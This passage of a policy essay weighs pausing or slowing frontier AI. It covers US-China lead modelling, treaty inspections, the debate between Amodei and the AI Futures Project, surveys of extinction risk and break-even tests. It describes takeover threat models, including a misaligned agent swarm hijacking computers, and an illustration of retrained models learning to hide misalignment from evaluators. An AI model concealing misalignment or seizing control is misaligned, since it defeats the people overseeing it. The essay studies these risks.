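The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at four to eight months. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says that top Chinese models are behind by "several months or more". As Gan explains, a halted leader would stay ahead for longer than that, because its rival would have less and less left to copy. If *u* is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research, then

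time to catch up / lead = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*.

A six-month lead lasts twelve months if *u* is about 3.9, which means 80 percent of the follower's progress comes from copying. If copying and the follower's own research contributed equally, the lead would last only about eight months.

In Gan's calibration, the probability of a catastrophe somewhere in the world is 80 percent if both countries race. A one-year pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, lowers it to 29 percent, compared with 27 percent for a joint pause. The follower would overtake the leader after a year, but a joint pause could continue, and two years of it would lower the risk to 7 percent.

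These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once either country finishes its climb, for example because its AI can stop a dangerous system elsewhere. If each country's danger lasts until its own climb is over, a two-year joint pause leaves a risk of 79 percent instead of 7 percent. Whether one country's pause protects the world therefore depends heavily on whether a safe AI in one country could control a dangerous AI in another, which is not guaranteed.

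A leader that slows down sharply could stay ahead for much longer than one that stops. In the same calibration, a leader that puts about 0.86 percent of its computing power into capability research, instead of the usual 50 percent, can stretch the eighteen-month climb to almost four years and still stay ahead. This is possible because the follower's research would run at only 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same capability. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up with a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12, so the size of the lead depends partly on chip export controls. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends tightening these controls to give the United States more time to manage the risks.

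The effect of a slowdown also depends on when it delays the leader. If the follower races, a ceiling on monthly risk or a rule that only older models may help with AI research lowers the leader's own risk but raises the world's. Both policies slow the leader mainly near the end, when the follower can catch up and have very capable systems too. Requiring minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research spreads the delay over the whole course of development.

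### How long an agreement can hold

Under a joint pause, each country has an incentive to advance in secret. Gan assigns illustrative values to the outcomes: 2.5 for a joint pause, 3.2 for cheating successfully, 1.0 for an open race and 0.6 for waiting while the other advances. If the other country would restart after catching a cheater, cheating has the same expected value as complying when the chance of being caught in time is 32 percent. Any higher chance makes cheating worse than complying, so inspections don't have to be perfect to deter it.

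Inspections have to detect cheating before the cheater catches up. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a secret program starts, the faster it could catch up. The follower would need 12 months if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Faster detection requires more inspection, and once the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, the necessary inspections cost as much as either country gains from the agreement. That happens 18.9 months into the pause, after which neither country has enough reason to keep paying for them.

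If both countries also did the same safety research, the agreement could last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of inspection would extend the original agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it would rule out any agreement from the start. These figures depend on values that Gan chose for illustration, so they can't be used to predict when a real treaty would fail. But they show why a treaty should become stricter over time, or limit the growth of computing power as well as its use.

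The AI Futures Project's preferred plan needs an agreement that lasts much longer. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause development in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and resume in 2040. Axios' *First look* reports that the plan would let companies in several countries advance slowly and openly, sharing everything except the trained models' weights.

### Amodei and the AI Futures Project

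In September 2026, Amodei wrote that pausing had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

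His plan begins with Anthropic admitting embedded evaluators, which it could do alone. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The steps need not happen in exactly that order.

In November, Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successors. He opposed a pause for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He also admitted a tension in Anthropic's strategy, because a leading company has more power to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the whole field.

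As evidence that Anthropic raises standards, its chief executive says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies usually become much more interested in the practices. This is relevant to whether a careful developer does more good by staying in the race, but it is his own account, and it doesn't show whether the improvement in standards outweighs the acceleration.

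The AI Futures Project's reply, written by Lifland, welcomes the waiting period but argues that it would gain little time. The group's model gives these median delays, with wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

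Anthropic has adopted the 14-day period as an experiment. The group also discusses delaying one large training run by six weeks. It estimates that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

Lifland thinks development needs to be slower for many years. No existing lead is long enough to allow this, so the United States would need an agreement with China. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would end the immediate pause he proposes and let development resume, as slowly as possible without losing the race. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require its companies to slow down with almost no preparation.

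Much of this dispute is about how much time safety research needs. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. A lead of four to eight months could cover about one year of that, but a second year would require a longer lead or an agreement. The proposed waiting period would provide at most five months. So even by his own estimate, international coordination is more urgent than its place at the end of his plan suggests.

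The objection to Lifland's plan is that a country that pauses first uses up its lead before anyone knows how China will respond. If talks failed after six months, about half of the time before China caught up would be gone, leaving less time for a slow, careful restart. The risk may be worth taking, since Fudenberg and Koh's example suggests that a fairly small chance of cooperation can justify an attempt. But a government would need a much better chance than one in six if it expected to lose far more than 1.5 percent of what it valued when an attempt failed.

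Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules and norms that govern it. But *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues that advocates of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate the benefits to the winner and neglect the alternatives. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have used the rivalry with China to argue for less regulation. The companies' interest is a reason to examine claims about the race carefully, but it doesn't make them false. An AI that its developers can't control would be about equally dangerous whichever country built it, so fear of the rival's values justifies racing only to the extent that the rival would otherwise build an AI it could control.

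### Should safety researchers leave the companies?

Employees face the question of replacement too. In October 2026, Bengio published an open letter asking those who truly prioritize safety to leave the frontier companies. He accepts that insiders have more information and resources to do good, but argues that the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that the United States must win the race against China, because he thinks neither country is prepared to build AI safely.

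Besides advising these researchers, Bengio is recruiting them for efforts like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. He says Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work that month.

In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026), who was about to join METR, writes that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September, describing colleagues who were resigned to the race and tried only to make their own work as safe as possible.

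The case for staying is that people can do some things only from inside. Almost a year before Bengio's letter, Carlsmith (2025) explained a move in the opposite direction in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He left a large funder of safety research to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Someone in that job can influence how a widely used system behaves, which is hard to do from outside. Employees can also act together. In July 2026, more than 1,300 people at frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, and their request carried weight partly because of where they worked.

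Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, thinks influence works best when some people cooperate with the companies and others put pressure on them, but that money and status draw too many toward cooperation. For example, he says that the field's largest funder has never directly funded advocacy for a pause, and that junior researchers hesitate to criticize the companies. He doesn't ask everyone inside to leave, but if he is right, the next person probably does more good outside, even if earlier people were right to go inside.

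Suppose a safety researcher contributes 1 unit of useful work a year at a company, and the company would hire a replacement who contributes 0.7. Leaving then reduces the company's useful work by only 0.3 units a year, so the researcher should leave for any outside work that produces more than that. If many researchers leave together, good replacements become scarce and the loss per person approaches the full unit. A mass departure would do the most damage to the companies with the most safety-minded staff, which may be the ones that outsiders least want to weaken. But it would put far more pressure on the companies than one resignation, and it might persuade governments that the danger is real.

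A researcher whose work nobody else could do, and whose warnings the company acts on, has a strong reason to stay. Someone who mainly makes the next model easier to sell has a much weaker reason, even if their job title mentions safety. Embedded evaluators are another possibility, since they can examine a company's unreleased models without depending on the company for their careers.

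## What current estimates imply

The halting test requires an estimate of how likely AI development is to end in disaster, and the funding test requires an estimate of how much safety work lowers that chance. Researchers and forecasters have published many estimates of the first but far fewer of the second, which are also based on less evidence.

### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the largest survey of AI researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which appeared in a journal in October 2025 but uses answers from October 2023. They asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Under that assumption, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. The mean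 was 9 percent, and 38 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more.

Each respondent also answered one of three more direct questions about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5 percent when the question covered any advance in AI but 10 percent when it covered only people's inability to control AI, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording seems to have doubled the typical answer. AI Impacts stresses in its *FAQ* on the survey that the median was at least 5 percent in every version, including one limited to the next 100 years. That is a fair reading if 5 percent is treated as a rough figure.

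Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for every occupation until 2116, although the two achievements are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents know AI well but may lack general forecasting skill.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records of prediction. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as an event in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10 percent if it is rapid. Such a catastrophe could fall far short of extinction, and the definition excludes an AI takeover that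 doesn't kill many people. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3 percent.

People who work on these dangers give much higher figures. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports estimates from 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in February 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause, was 25 percent. The mean was 34 percent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. People who think the danger is negligible would be unlikely to attend such a summit, so the survey probably overstates how worried experts are in general. One commenter thought the attendees represented only about 30 percent of thinking on the subject.

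The older survey may now understate the worry among AI researchers. In 2023, 35 percent of its respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Sandle (November 2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ too much to show how far opinion has changed, and neither measures the probability that researchers assign to disaster.

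### What named researchers mean by their figures

The best-known recent estimate comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that he said present models pose little risk. He is worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve their own successors.

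His figure therefore combines the chance that such a system arrives within ten years with the chance that it kills everyone. If someone put the chance of arrival in that time at 50 percent, a 10 percent overall risk would mean a 20 percent risk once it arrived. The halting test requires the chance of disaster if the program continues to completion, which a ten-year figure may understate.

Other people's figures are for different events. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives estimates from Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) covers a warning by the AI safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic. Another safety researcher, Buck Shlegeris, gave his figure in a comment on the survey of safety leaders.

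| Person | Estimate | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | None stated |
| Musk | Up to 20% | AI catastrophe | None stated |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated |
| Shlegeris | About 35% | AI takeover | Ten years |
| Jurkovic | 50% | "Risk to humanity" | 2030 |

Some of these people disagree less than their numbers suggest. Shlegeris mostly agrees with Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, about what would follow a takeover. Greenblatt expects that about half of the people alive at the time would die, and puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at around 25 percent. On that view, a 35 percent chance of takeover implies about a 9 percent chance of extinction, which is close to Hubinger's figure.

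Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support such estimates and that the numbers lend false authority to a wild claim. She also restates Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which shows how easily a deadline gets changed in retelling. She is right that nobody can count how often superintelligence has gone wrong. But a company that continues is also judging that the danger is low enough, whether or not it states a number. The estimates are opinions, and the sensible way to use them is to see which decisions remain justified across the whole range.

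### What safety work adds

Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of disaster. A direct measurement would require two worlds that differ only in how much safety work they do. People who estimate the risk today have presumably allowed for the safety work they expect, so the relevant gain is the effect of doing more than that.

The most detailed comparison of this kind is Gan's model, in which a year of safety research before any advance lowers the risk from 75 to 8 percent. That gain of 67 points rests on the AI Futures Project's judgments. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a draft plan with a far less hopeful outlook, written for a responsible company that has a lead of 1 to 12 months and would spend most of it on safety. According to the plan, a takeover by misaligned AI is still "arguably the most likely outcome". The plan gives no percentage,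 but if that is right, the gain from such a lead must be much smaller than Gan's model implies.

The effect of a deliberate slowdown could be far from the eight-point gap between the Forecasting Research Institute's figures of 2 percent for slow progress and 10 percent for rapid progress. Its forecasters did argue that rapid progress leaves less time to adapt, but the two scenarios also contain different AI, a capable assistant in the slow one and a system that can match or surpass the best humans in the rapid one. Progress that turned out to be slow by itself would also suggest that powerful AI is hard to build, whereas forcing progress to be slow would give a government no such evidence.

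The closest thing to direct evidence is how often successive models misbehave. Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that more powerful models follow users' intentions better most of the time, though their failures can be more severe. Even if the executives are right, newer models may not be less dangerous. If a new model misbehaves half as often but each failure does three times as much damage, the expected damage rises by half. The trend toward better behavior can also reverse, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

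A fall in misbehavior from one model to the next doesn't show how much safety research contributed. The newer model is usually more capable, and Ren and colleagues found that greater capability by itself raises scores on many safety tests. To measure that contribution, a developer would have to train the same model with and without a new safety method. That would show the method's effect on the tests, but not its effect on the chance of disaster.

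Testing also provides little information about rare failures. If a model passes all of 10,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 300 failures. A swarm of agents can reach a million uses quickly, and some failures of a much stronger system might be irreversible.

The largest doubt is about what the tests detect. Growiec and Prettner distinguish aligning today's language models, which means gradually reducing unwanted outputs, from giving a far more powerful AI goals compatible with human flourishing. Success at the first may not lead to success at the second. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, likewise says researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

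Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a strategy that depends on this point. Developers would look for warning signs of misalignment in a model, go back and change the training if they found any, and repeat until the signs disappeared. The essay's hypothesis is that this would probably take fairly few rounds and that the resulting model would very likely be aligned, though its author is not certain of either.

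Suppose developers retrain 100 misaligned models. Retraining fixes 60, teaches 20 to hide the problem, and leaves 20 still showing warning signs. Of the 80 that look safe, a quarter are misaligned. Now suppose a stronger generation is better at hiding, so that retraining fixes 40 and teaches 40 to hide. Developers would see the same test results, with 80 models looking safe, but half of those 80 would be misaligned.

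### The break-even test

The table below uses the median answers of the AI researchers and the safety leaders, along with Jurkovic's estimate, which matches Irving's 50 percent chance that everyone dies. For now, the table counts every outcome short of disaster as a success. The first two break-even probabilities come from Bostrom's go/no-go model. The third is illustrative and assumes that a halt will certainly lead to a later attempt with an 80 percent chance of success.

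| Break-even probability | 95% chance of success (AI researchers) | 75% (safety leaders) | 50% (Jurkovic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, very long lives | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| 67%, 20 extra years | Continue | Continue | Halt |
| 80%, later attempt | Continue | Halt, but a 5-point gain makes the options equal | Halt |

A one-point gain in the probability of success changes none of these decisions. A five-point gain brings one of them exactly to break-even, so any research cost would make halting slightly better. At a 50 percent chance of success, research would have to add more than 17 points to justify continuing in the second row and more than 30 in the third. At a 95 percent chance, a five-point gain would remove the entire risk of failure.

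For people now alive, the decision depends mostly on how much longer success would let them live. With 40 years left on average, they should accept a 95 percent chance of success if it would add more than about 2 years to their lives. At 75 percent it would have to add more than 13 years, and at 50 percent more than 40. Research that raised the chance from 75 to 76 percent would lower the required gain by only about eight months.

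The AI Futures Project's example of a 75 percent risk would add a column with a 25 percent chance of success, and halting would be better in that column's last two rows. Halting would still be better there under the group's risk cap, which raises the chance of success to 60 percent. A gain of 67 points, like the one in Gan's model, would make continuing better in both rows.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, asked 111 national security practitioners and policymakers to apply a version of the break-even test. Mauro (2026) summarizes their views in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. According to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61 percent thought the chance of an AI catastrophe was at or above the threshold they would set for continuing development to maintain US leadership. The comparison is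 useful because each person uses the same idea of catastrophe for both numbers. It doesn't show that 61 percent want a halt, since someone might prefer to slow down or add safeguards. The survey closed before several incidents in which developers lost control of their models, and those incidents might have raised the figure.

### Which inputs reverse the answer

The safety leaders' estimate lies between the two higher break-even probabilities, so it is useful for testing how much each input matters. Using their mean answer instead of the median lowers the chance of success from 75 to 66 percent. They were asked about danger from all causes, so counting only the danger from AI raises the chance of success. It rises to 83 percent if AI accounts for two-thirds of the total danger, the share that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives it for catastrophes under rapid progress.

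The gain from safety work can vary too. If safety research were as productive as Gan inferred, a year's pause with the usual share of it would raise the chance of success from 75 to about 90 percent. The same pause would raise it to just under 80 percent if the research were only a quarter as productive.

| Change to one input | Chance of success | Break-even at 67% | Break-even at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
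| None | 75% | Continue | Halt |
| Mean answer instead of median | 66% | Switches to halt | Halt |
| Only AI's share of the danger | 83% | Continue | Switches to continue |
| One-point gain | 76% | Continue | Halt |
| Five-point gain | 80% | Continue | Options become equal |
| Year's pause, research as productive as inferred | 90% | Continue | Switches to continue |
| Year's pause, research a quarter as productive | Just under 80% | Continue | Halt |

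A five-point gain in the probability of success does not change the decision, but switching between the mean and the median does, even though that choice is a matter of statistical taste. With the mean, the probability of success is so close to 67 percent that a one-point change would reverse the decision again, and nobody's estimate is accurate to one point.

A different value for halting would also reverse some of these decisions. If the later attempt had only a 90 percent chance of taking place, the threshold for continuing would fall from 80 to 72 percent, and someone with the safety leaders' median estimate should continue. By contrast, the planner in Growiec and Prettner's main case accepts a risk of at most 0.28 percent, so halting is better at all three estimates of success, including 95 percent.

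How disaster is defined matters most to someone who counts only people now alive. Suppose a takeover killed half of them at once, in line with Greenblatt's estimate, and the rest lived out their remaining 40 years. People would then live an average of 20 more years after a disaster, instead of none. If success would add 20 years to the original 40, the break-even probability of success falls from 67 to 50 percent. Shlegeris's 35 percent chance of takeover leaves a 65 percent chance of avoiding one, which is slightly too low to justify continuing under the first threshold but easily high enough under the second. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future should not make this adjustment, because they would count a permanent takeover as a near-total loss whether it killed everyone or only half.

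The AI researchers' 95 percent is less reassuring than it looks, because many of the outcomes they consider likely are neither disasters nor great successes. Their median probability was only 10 percent for an extremely good outcome and 5 percent for an extremely bad one. Medians from separate answers don't describe any one person, but suppose someone held both views and thought that everything in between would leave people about as well off as a halt. The choice would then depend only on the chance of an extremely good outcome as a share of the combined chance of the two extremes, which is 10/15, or 67 percent. That is level with the second threshold and well below the third, so halting becomes better in the last row of the table.

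Small gains matter more on this view. If safety work moved two percentage points of probability from the extremely bad outcome to the extremely good one, the share would rise to 12/15, or exactly 80 percent. A three-point gain would make continuing the better choice.
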